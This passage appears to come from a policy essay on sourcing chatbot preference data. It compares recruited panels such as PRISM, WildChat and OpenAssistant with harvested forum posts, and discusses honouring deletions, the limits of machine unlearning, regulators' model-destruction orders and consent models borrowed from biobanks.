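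The project also exposed a weakness in the method. Raters can choose only among the answers a model offers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every answer is secular, raters can't express a preference for the religious one. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, the values in 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with "diverse values" raised this to 60%, and the team used this way of prompting to build Community Alignment.

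To test the method, the team reused the questions PRISM's participants had asked but had an AI model choose the preferred answers in their place. This was research, as the consent form had promised, but people who agree to share their opinions may care whether those opinions are used.

### Asking the public for principles

A developer can also ask people for general rules and train a model to follow them. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online discussion tool. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

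The organisers did not simply choose the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement $s$ received a score for agreement across the groups $g$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, just short of the 0.723 cut-off. A statement with 95% support in one group and 30% in the other scored only 0.285. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that the software has identified. But it doesn't protect a few people scattered across both groups, such as those hiding from violent relatives.

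Participants knew more about the purpose than most forum posters do. The instructions told them that AI researchers were running the exercise and that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their principles. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and did about as well on mathematics and language. About half of the ideas in the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Huang and colleagues published the votes under random identifiers and had not collected names. This protects participants but would make it hard to find someone's votes if that person later wanted them removed.

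The organisers could not measure how closely the model followed the rules, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had studied this for individual principles. Participants also saw no examples of a model's behaviour. Most people can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but their agreement doesn't determine what it should tell the woman about her brother.

OpenAI's later work used concrete cases. In early 2025 it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on about 1,000 people in 19 countries who each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and differed most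 on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used the participants' input as evidence but made the decisions itself, adopting some of the resulting proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It also published the dataset for other researchers. But it didn't show participants the proposed rules to check that it had understood their views, and it acknowledged that its interpretation might not match what they meant.

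### Volunteers who write the conversations

OpenAssistant may be the closest substitute for a forum. In this project, more than 13,500 unpaid volunteers wrote messages to train a chatbot. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Some volunteers wrote questions, others answered as the assistant would, and others ranked the answers. Since people wrote nearly all the replies, a volunteer who disliked the existing answers could write a better one.

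The organisers told volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset, then released it under a permissive licence. Moderators could remove messages, and the project kept removed messages in its records but did not export them for training. Removing a message would not delete it from copies that others had already downloaded, so this could only partly help a volunteer who changed their mind after publication.

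OpenAssistant attracted a narrow group. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and their median age was 26. A few very active people wrote much of the data. Over 95% of those surveyed were glad to have taken part, though the organisers recruited respondents on the project's chat server, where unhappy volunteers were less likely to be. The project had far better consent than a forum whose posts are harvested, but its members' views on elderly parents could easily be less useful than those of a family forum.

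### Free access in exchange for chat logs

From April 2023, the Allen Institute for AI and its partners let anyone use chatbots built on OpenAI's models without paying or opening an account. In return, they collected the conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses over about a year. Free access was expensive enough that the team had to suspend the GPT-4 service for several months.

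Users had to agree twice. On one screen, they agreed that the team could use the data for research and product development, share it with third parties and keep it for as long as necessary. On a second, they confirmed that it could be "published or shared". The terms made publication clear but described the purpose only vaguely. Without accounts, users would also have had difficulty withdrawing, because they had no simple way to prove which conversations were theirs.

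Other researchers have since used the logs in many ways. *WildVis* (2024) let the public search them and showed how to explore one user's conversation patterns. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked conversations from the same scrambled internet address to study how people's use of chatbots changes. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 conversations to find where the chatbot had failed users, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined the stories that people wrote with it. The terms allow these uses, but a user in 2023 could hardly have predicted them. *AI Fiction in the Wild* also reports that researchers found personal information the automatic filters had missed. WildChat's creators then took steps to remove it, but older copies may still contain it.

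WildChat shows what people ask when they want an answer. One user asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed, then requested code for a web page. But the logs contain no comparisons between answers, so a developer still has to find people to judge the answers.

### How recruited data compares with a forum's

Forums provide much more data than recruitment does, but recruitment costs less than that difference suggests. PRISM paid about £15,750 in wages, or 58 pence for each of its 27,172 comparisons. The table applies that rate to the forum datasets described earlier.

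| Forum data | Comparisons | Wages at PRISM's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | £223,000 |
| Kumar and colleagues' Reddit training set | 1.37 million | £794,000 |
| StackExchange pairs in the 2025 Qwen work | 15 million | £8.7 million |

Fees and staff would add to these figures, and paying Meta's rates would multiply them. But at PRISM's rate, even the largest figure is far less than Google reportedly pays Reddit each year. A developer may also need fewer comparisons. In the Qwen work, forum votes added little on computer code when there were already about 800,000 purpose-made comparisons. That many would cost around £464,000.

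Forums have a stronger advantage in realism. A paid rater judges advice about a stranger's brother, who may be invented, and then moves on to the next task. A forum regular advises a woman who may return to report that the advice went badly, in front of people who will remember it. This advantage applies more to replies than to votes, since a passing voter may know no more about the family than a paid rater does. Zent and colleagues argue that crowdsourced judgements lose the context in which people make real decisions, and that collecting them only once treats them as fixed. The second criticism also applies to a harvested forum archive, which is fixed when it is copied.

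It is harder to say whether recruited participants or forum members are more honest. Kirk and colleagues warn that a participant might give a high score to an offensive model because arguing with it is more entertaining, and that people paid to take part may not report their true preferences. Forum members may write to win approval, but a pseudonym can also let them admit what they would never tell a researcher. WildChat's anonymity let people ask candid questions and send toxic messages, and two automatic filters between them flagged over 10% of users' messages as toxic.

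Researchers who recruit participants can at least choose and measure their sample. PRISM overrepresents white, Western and educated people, but its creators know this and can correct for some of it. That is seldom possible with data from a pseudonymous forum.

None of these projects trained one model on a forum's judgements and another on recruited people's judgements of the same questions, then compared the models' advice. The nearest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower among PRISM's participants than on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers, while some open models ranked higher. The two groups also discussed different topics, so the result doesn't show which source produces a better model, but it suggests that a developer can't expect the same values after swapping one source for another.

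### When recruitment is enough

Recruitment can replace harvesting public conversations when a developer wants a general assistant to be clear, careful and polite, because many people can judge those qualities and a developer can recruit enough of them. It can also replace harvesting for most persona training. A developer who wants a blunt, seasoned adviser can pay a writer to invent one, or hire a forum regular to help instead of copying that person's old posts.

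If the model is meant to reflect one forum's judgement, a general panel can't supply it. The developer could recruit raters from the forum, with the moderators' agreement, and pay them to judge new questions. If the developer has permission to use the archive, an outside panel is more useful as a check. The panel could include people who have cared for a parent with dementia, and review a few hundred of the forum's preferred answers. Where the panel disagrees with an answer, the developer should find out whether the forum's members know something outsiders don't or have grown used to bad advice.

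Ordinary panels include too few people with rare experiences. If a condition affects one person in 5,000, there is about an even chance that none of Community Alignment's 3,603 raters has it. A developer would have to recruit people with the condition through clinics or patient groups, and should pay them for knowledge that few others have.

Messages from people in crisis are even harder to collect this way. PRISM's participants could choose their own topics, yet an automatic filter flagged self-harm in only 24 of the 38,183 texts they wrote. WildChat probably captured more such messages, but people in distress had to agree to have their conversations published before they could use the chatbot, the same problem as at Crisis Text Line. A better approach is to work with a charity to recruit people who have recovered, and let them donate old messages or write new ones with a clinician's support.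 They may remember a crisis differently from how they experienced it, and the project can't include people who did not survive. If a detector trained on these examples still misses people in danger, there is a stronger case for restricted access to real posts.

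## Honour deletion, withdrawal and changes of purpose

A volunteer who helped to train a model may later want to withdraw, and a forum member whom nobody asked for consent may delete what they wrote. In both cases the developer has to find every copy of the text and decide what to do about models already trained on it.

People often delete their posts on the forums that interest developers most. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users had deleted about 48% of posts on three Reddit advice forums, compared with 32% on a group of other sensitive forums and 20% on technology forums. Most did so within a week. Of the 30 people Reagle interviewed, ten had deleted posts because they feared exposure and nine because they had got their answer. A developer can't tell these motives apart, so it should treat every deletion as a withdrawal.

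### Where a deleted post persists

Suppose the woman with the family quarrel posted on Reddit and deletes her question a week after the wedding.

| Where the post persists | What removal takes | Whether anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | Deleting the post, and separately any comment that copies it | Yes, by reading the thread |
| Public archives | A request to each archive | Partly, if the archive lets people search by username |
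| A released dataset | A corrected version, and deletion by everyone who downloaded the old one | Only for the published version |
| Preference pairs | Dropping every pair that uses her question | Yes, if the developer kept the post's identifier |
| The reward model | Retraining without those pairs | Only through the developer's records |
| The chatbot | Retraining from a point before it first learned from the post | Tests can find memorised text but can't prove there is none |
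| Models trained on the chatbot's answers | Discarding affected answers and retraining | Hardly ever, since nobody may know which models used them |

Even on the forum, deletion may be incomplete. On AmItheAsshole, a bot copies each new post into a comment, without the username, so that the discussion still makes sense if the author deletes the post. Closing an account may not remove the posts either. According to ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' policies, Reddit users who want their posts gone must delete them before deleting their accounts. Reagle did see Reddit removing posts after 90 days, apparently because their authors had closed their accounts, but Reddit had not documented the practice.

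Archives copy posts quickly, often before the author has second thoughts. Pushshift accepted removal requests, but its backlog at one point exceeded a year. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* lists this failure among the reported reasons Pushshift lost access to Reddit's data. A newer archive, Arctic Shift, has a removal form and a username search. Its developer, Heitmann, also links in *Arctic Shift* to the separate forms for Pushshift and another archive, PullPush, so the woman would have to find and fill in at least three. Until she does, anyone can open her thread and see the deleted text by using a browser extension that fetches it from Arctic Shift, which Fubwubs describes in *Privacy policy for Reddit Uncensored*.

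Researchers still rely on these archives. For *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) took over 22 million posts and comments from Arctic Shift. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both Arctic Shift and Pushshift for *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Before measuring how toxic the discussions were, they dropped posts marked as deleted or removed. That is sensible, but it catches only the deletions that an archive has recorded. To catch the rest, a team has to check each post's current status on Reddit.

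Once a dataset is public, its creator can't recall the copies, as happened with the million Bluesky posts. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found in 2021 that researchers kept using two face recognition datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, after their creators withdrew them.

Preference pairs are easier to correct. When the woman deletes her question, the developer should drop all three pairs made from her thread. If only the person who wrote "talk to your brother first" withdraws, the developer should drop the two pairs that contain that reply and can keep the one that compares the doctor's assessment with the public scene. The developer can do this in seconds if it recorded which posts went into which pair. If it stripped out the post identifiers along with the usernames, it may have to search millions of pairs for her wording.

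Most of Reagle's interviewees who gave a view weren't worried that their deleted posts survived elsewhere, provided nobody could connect the posts to them. Twitter users, by contrast, expressed discomfort about research on deleted tweets, though pseudonyms probably explain some of the difference. Reagle asked about archives and bots, not AI training. Only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, so those who most wanted to be left alone are probably missing.

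Developers who wait two months before collecting posts would avoid copying most of the posts that people delete. Reagle followed more than 5,000 new posts for 100 days and found that by day 40 there were only a few deletions a day.

### How platforms pass deletions on

A developer learns of later deletions only if someone reports them. Reddit's policy bars licensees from using deleted posts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Reddit requires licensees to connect to its Compliance API, which notifies them automatically when a user deletes something.

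Other platforms have similar systems. X's *Privacy and control are essential* tells developers to delete stored posts as soon as reasonably possible after users delete them, or within 24 hours of a request. X also sends its largest customers a nearly live stream of deletions and edits. Meta emails app developers when users ask for their data to be deleted (Efrus, *User Data Deletion Requests*, 2024). These systems show that prompt notice is feasible at scale. They offer less evidence about trained models, and X has not let developers use its posts to train foundation models since June 2025 (TechBriefly, *X bans AI training on platform content*, 2025).

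Deleted posts are central to Reddit's case against Anthropic. *Reddit sues Anthropic over AI scraping that retained users’ deleted posts* quotes the complaint, in which Reddit alleges that Anthropic, unlike its competitors, refused to agree to remove deleted posts from its systems. According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit also argues that without a licence or a connection to the Compliance API, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts are still embedded in Claude. PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training* reports that Reddit wants Anthropic to stop using commercially any technology derived from Reddit content, potentially including Claude. Anthropic disputes the claims, and no court has yet ruled on their merits.

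Even a connection confirms only that the developer received the notice, not whether a model trained last year still contains the woman's words. According to the passages quoted from the complaint, licensees must delete "that content", which plainly covers stored copies. Reddit hasn't published its licences, so outsiders can't tell whether Google or OpenAI must also rebuild preference pairs or retrain any models.

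### Filter, retrain or unlearn

A developer who learns of a deletion after training has three technical options.

The developer can filter the post out before the next training run. This takes little work and is reliable if the developer also searches for copies, such as the bot's comment. Filtering doesn't change the current model, so its value depends on how soon the developer replaces that model. A model whose weights anyone can download may stay in use for years.

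The developer can retrain the model without the post. Pistilli and Trevelin warn that patterns a model has already learned may leave residual effects even after retraining. This can happen if the developer starts from a version already trained on the post, or trains on the old model's answers. Otherwise, the new model cannot learn from the post. How much retraining is needed depends on where the post first entered. If it appeared only in preference training, the developer can go back to the version saved just before that stage. If it was also in the general web text, the developer has to repeat the whole process, which no company will do for one post. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a design that requires less retraining. The developer trains separate models on separate portions of the data and combines their outputs, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. But large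 chatbots are normally single models trained on all the data together.

The third option is machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove something it learned. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), the traditional aim is a model that behaves indistinguishably from one retrained without the data. Most requests concern particular texts, but some methods try to remove all of a model's information about a person or other entity. The woman might ask for either. Removing her post would not affect a reply in which somebody else described her mother's dementia.

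The best recent evidence on unlearning is discouraging. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to memorise the birth years, blood types, insurance numbers and Canadian postcodes of 400 invented people. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these facts and tried to recover them.

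Several of the methods train the model to do badly on the text it should forget. This can push the correct answer to the bottom of the model's ranking without erasing it, so Hu and colleagues read the ranking upside down. At each position $t$ of a postcode they chose

$$v_t = \arg\min_{v \in \tilde{V}_t} P(v \mid q, v_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the question with the start of its answer, $v_{<t}$ is the part of the postcode recovered so far, and $\tilde{V}_t$ contains only letters or only digits, depending on the position. In other words, they took the character the model considered least likely. After one method, the model answered ordinary questions with nonsense and appeared to have forgotten every postcode. The upside-down reading recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes, on a measure that counts correct characters. Random guessing would get about 7%.

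Another method taught the model to reply that it didn't know. The researchers still recovered most of the birth years and blood types by looking for the most likely valid answer. Negative preference optimisation resisted better, but when they generated many candidate postcodes, the closest one was nearer the truth than the best of the same number of random guesses. A model retrained without the facts showed no such recovery, which suggests that the other models still contained traces of them.

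The postcode test was small, covering only five invented people, and the researchers needed the model's internal probabilities, which users of a closed chatbot don't normally see. But *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering much of the knowledge that models were supposed to have forgotten just by emphasising keywords in the prompt. Across six unlearning methods and three models, it found that methods tended either to leave knowledge recoverable or to badly damage the model's general performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites other work in which rephrasing a question or translating it into another language was enough to recover information.

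Unlearning may still be useful as a stopgap. If a chatbot is repeating the woman's account of her mother's illness, making that harder this week is better than waiting six months for a new model. A filter that blocks the passage from its answers would serve the same purpose. The developer should describe either measure as suppression, because nobody can yet show that a method reliably erases a post from a large model.

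### Removing a sentence and removing a norm

Unlearning research mostly concerns facts and passages, where it is clear what counts as success. A model that was never trained on the woman's post could not reproduce it, so if the model still does, unlearning has failed.

The forum's preference for caution, by contrast, does not depend on any one person. Suppose a reward model learns from 1,000 comparisons, of which 700 favour caution and 300 favour confrontation. If one person withdraws a comparison that favoured caution, the predicted preference for caution falls from 70% to 69.97%. Even if the developer perfectly retrained the model without that comparison, fully honouring the withdrawal, the model's advice would not change.

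A group's withdrawal can change the model's preference. If one forum supplied 400 of those comparisons, 360 of them for caution, its departure would leave 340 against 260, and the preference for caution would fall to 57%. A developer who has an agreement with a community should therefore be able to retrain without that community's data, and should keep the version of the model from before the data was added. For an individual, a promise about stored text and future use is more useful.

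Norms can also spread between models more easily than sentences. When a developer trains a second model on a chatbot's answers, the woman's exact words will carry over only if they appear in those answers, but a habit of recommending lawyers could appear in thousands of them. Deleting answers that mention families or lawyers may not stop the habit from spreading. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls, although there was no mention of owls in them. The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point, so it probably matters most when a company uses one of its own models to train another.

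### When regulators order a company to destroy a model

Destroying a model removes both the sentence and the norm learned from it, and US regulators have sometimes required this. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

The commission's case against Everalbum, settled in January 2021, is closer to the woman's situation. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It had also used users' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete the photos from deactivated accounts, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built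 with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

These orders established that a company can't always keep what it learned from data it should not have had. But the cases involved deception or children's data, not general chatbots trained on public posts, and they didn't give individual users a right to have a model destroyed. A regulator would find it hard to justify scrapping a system that millions of people use because of one deleted thread. The threat of a deletion order is more credible against a small model, such as a persona, built mainly from one improperly obtained archive.

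European regulators have similar powers. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB said authorities could order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if necessary, the model itself. France's CNIL accepts that retraining may be disproportionate and recommends filters on a model's output in such cases. If the developer relied on consent, the GDPR lets people withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful.

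### Research data in a product, safety data in a persona

A developer can respect every deletion and still betray people's trust by using their posts for a new purpose. Suppose a university, with the moderators' approval, gathers threads from the family forum to study financial abuse of elderly people. It labels the woman's thread and trains a detector that rates messages for risk. Two years later, a company licenses the labelled threads and uses them to build a character who talks like a worried daughter, for an app that keeps lonely people company.

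No new information about the woman has left the dataset, but almost none of the reasons for the first use apply to the second. The detector might have protected someone like her mother and could not generate text, whereas the character generates text that imitates people in distress, for the company's profit. The members who supported the research and the moderators who approved it have no reason to support the character.

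The GDPR requires a company that wants to reuse personal data for a new purpose without consent to consider how closely that purpose relates to the original one, the setting in which people gave the data, how sensitive it is, the possible consequences for them, and the safeguards. Using the detector's data to build a better detector would probably pass this test, while a reuse like the companion character would probably fail. The law is more lenient about reuse for research, but that leniency doesn't extend to later use of the data in a commercial product.

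Vague consent forms make such disputes more likely. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe with high rates of diabetes. The tribe understood the project to be about diabetes, but the form referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The form arguably permitted these studies, but the university lost the tribe's trust by relying on it. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 and returned the samples.

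Pistilli and Trevelin warn that a later developer may not know whose data a model learned from, so it is often impossible to ask contributors for consent again when a new use comes up. The team that collects the data therefore has to set limits on its use at the start, write them into the licence and keep a way of reaching contributors.

### Broad and dynamic consent in biobanks

Biobanks, which store samples and health records for future research, have dealt with unforeseen uses for decades. Most rely on broad consent, under which people agree to a general category of research and a committee decides whether each project fits. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 for health-related research. Participants who leave can choose no further contact, no further access to their records, or no further use of their data and samples. UK Biobank says it can't withdraw data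 from completed research.

Broad consent protects participants only to the extent that the category of permitted uses is clearly defined. In 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had given insurance companies access to data, although it had earlier said that insurers would not get it. UK Biobank replied that the projects were health-related research on data without names, and that its earlier assurance had concerned information about identifiable people. Both readings were possible, so participants and managers could understand the category differently. "Research to improve AI" would be a far worse category because it could cover both the detector and the companion.

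Dynamic consent, which Kaye and colleagues set out in 2015, lets participants use a website or app to see what researchers are doing with their data, approve or refuse new projects, and change their minds. This deals well with the companion character, because the company would have to describe the character and ask participants to approve it. But people move, lose interest or tire of requests, and those who keep answering may differ from those who stop. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg argued in 2013 that it could also shift responsibility for judging projects from ethics committees to participants, who have less time and expertise.

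Both models rely on people having joined knowingly and given a contact address, which forum posters did not do. Reagle got a 7% response rate from people who had mostly posted within the past few weeks, and fewer than 2% of those using throwaway accounts replied. People who signed up for a project would surely reply more often, but a developer who asks them again after five years should still expect many not to reply.

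The two models can be combined. A developer could ask once for consent to a narrow category, such as detecting financial abuse, and have an outside committee that includes contributors check each project within it. Anything beyond the category would need a new request, and a contributor who doesn't reply has to be treated as having refused. Otherwise, the conversations of contributors who have lost touch will be used in every new product.

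### A promise a developer could keep

Developers are tempted to write that people can withdraw "at any time", as the Belmont Report recommends. For a trained model, that is true only of future use. A developer that had collected the family forum's threads with permission, to train a detector, could honestly promise this:

> If you delete your post or withdraw your permission, we will delete our copies within 30 days of learning about it and tell everyone we gave them to. We will not use the post in any training that starts after that. Models we have already trained may keep what they learned from it, and we can't reliably remove that. We will retire each of those models within 18 months. If you tell us that one of them repeats your words, we will block the passage. We will not publish the models' weights or train other models on their output. We use your post only to help a model recognise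 financial abuse. We will ask before using it for anything else, and if you don't answer, we won't use it that way.

The developer could choose different numbers, but it has to be able to meet each one. A company that releases a model's weights would have to replace two of the sentences with a plain warning that it can't recall the model.

An outsider can't confirm that the developer kept this promise just by talking to the model. Reciting the woman's post suggests a breach, but a model trained on the post may not recite it if the auditor uses the wrong prompt. Statistical tests for whether a model was trained on a given text are also unreliable. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that these tests barely beat guessing on large language models in most settings. An auditor therefore needs the developer's records as well as access to the model.

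| Record | What an auditor can test with it |
|---|---|
| A log of deletions and withdrawals, with the time each arrived and the time staff acted | Whether the developer met the 30-day limit |
| A map from each post's identifier to the pairs and labels made from it | Whether deleting a post also removed everything derived from it |
| A fixed list of the data in each training run, with its start date | Whether a withdrawn post entered a later run |
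| A family tree of models, showing which earlier model or output each one learned from | Whether anyone trained a new model on an old one's answers |
| A register of permitted purposes and of each project that used the data | Whether a safety dataset turned up in a persona |
| A list of recipients, with their confirmations of deletion | Whether requests travelled beyond the developer |
| Retirement dates, and logs of which models are still running | Whether old models really went out of use |

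These records create a small privacy problem, because the developer has to keep a list of posts it must not use. It can store a scrambled code for each post's identifier instead of the text, and restrict who can see the list. It also needs to search for close copies, because a bot may repeat a post in a comment that has a different identifier.

The auditor should be able to check the records independently. With the platform's help, the auditor can write invented posts, let them enter the developer's data in the usual way, and then delete half of them. After 30 days, the deleted posts should be gone from the stored files, the pairs and the next training list, while the others should still be there. If all the posts are missing, the developer may have recognised the test.
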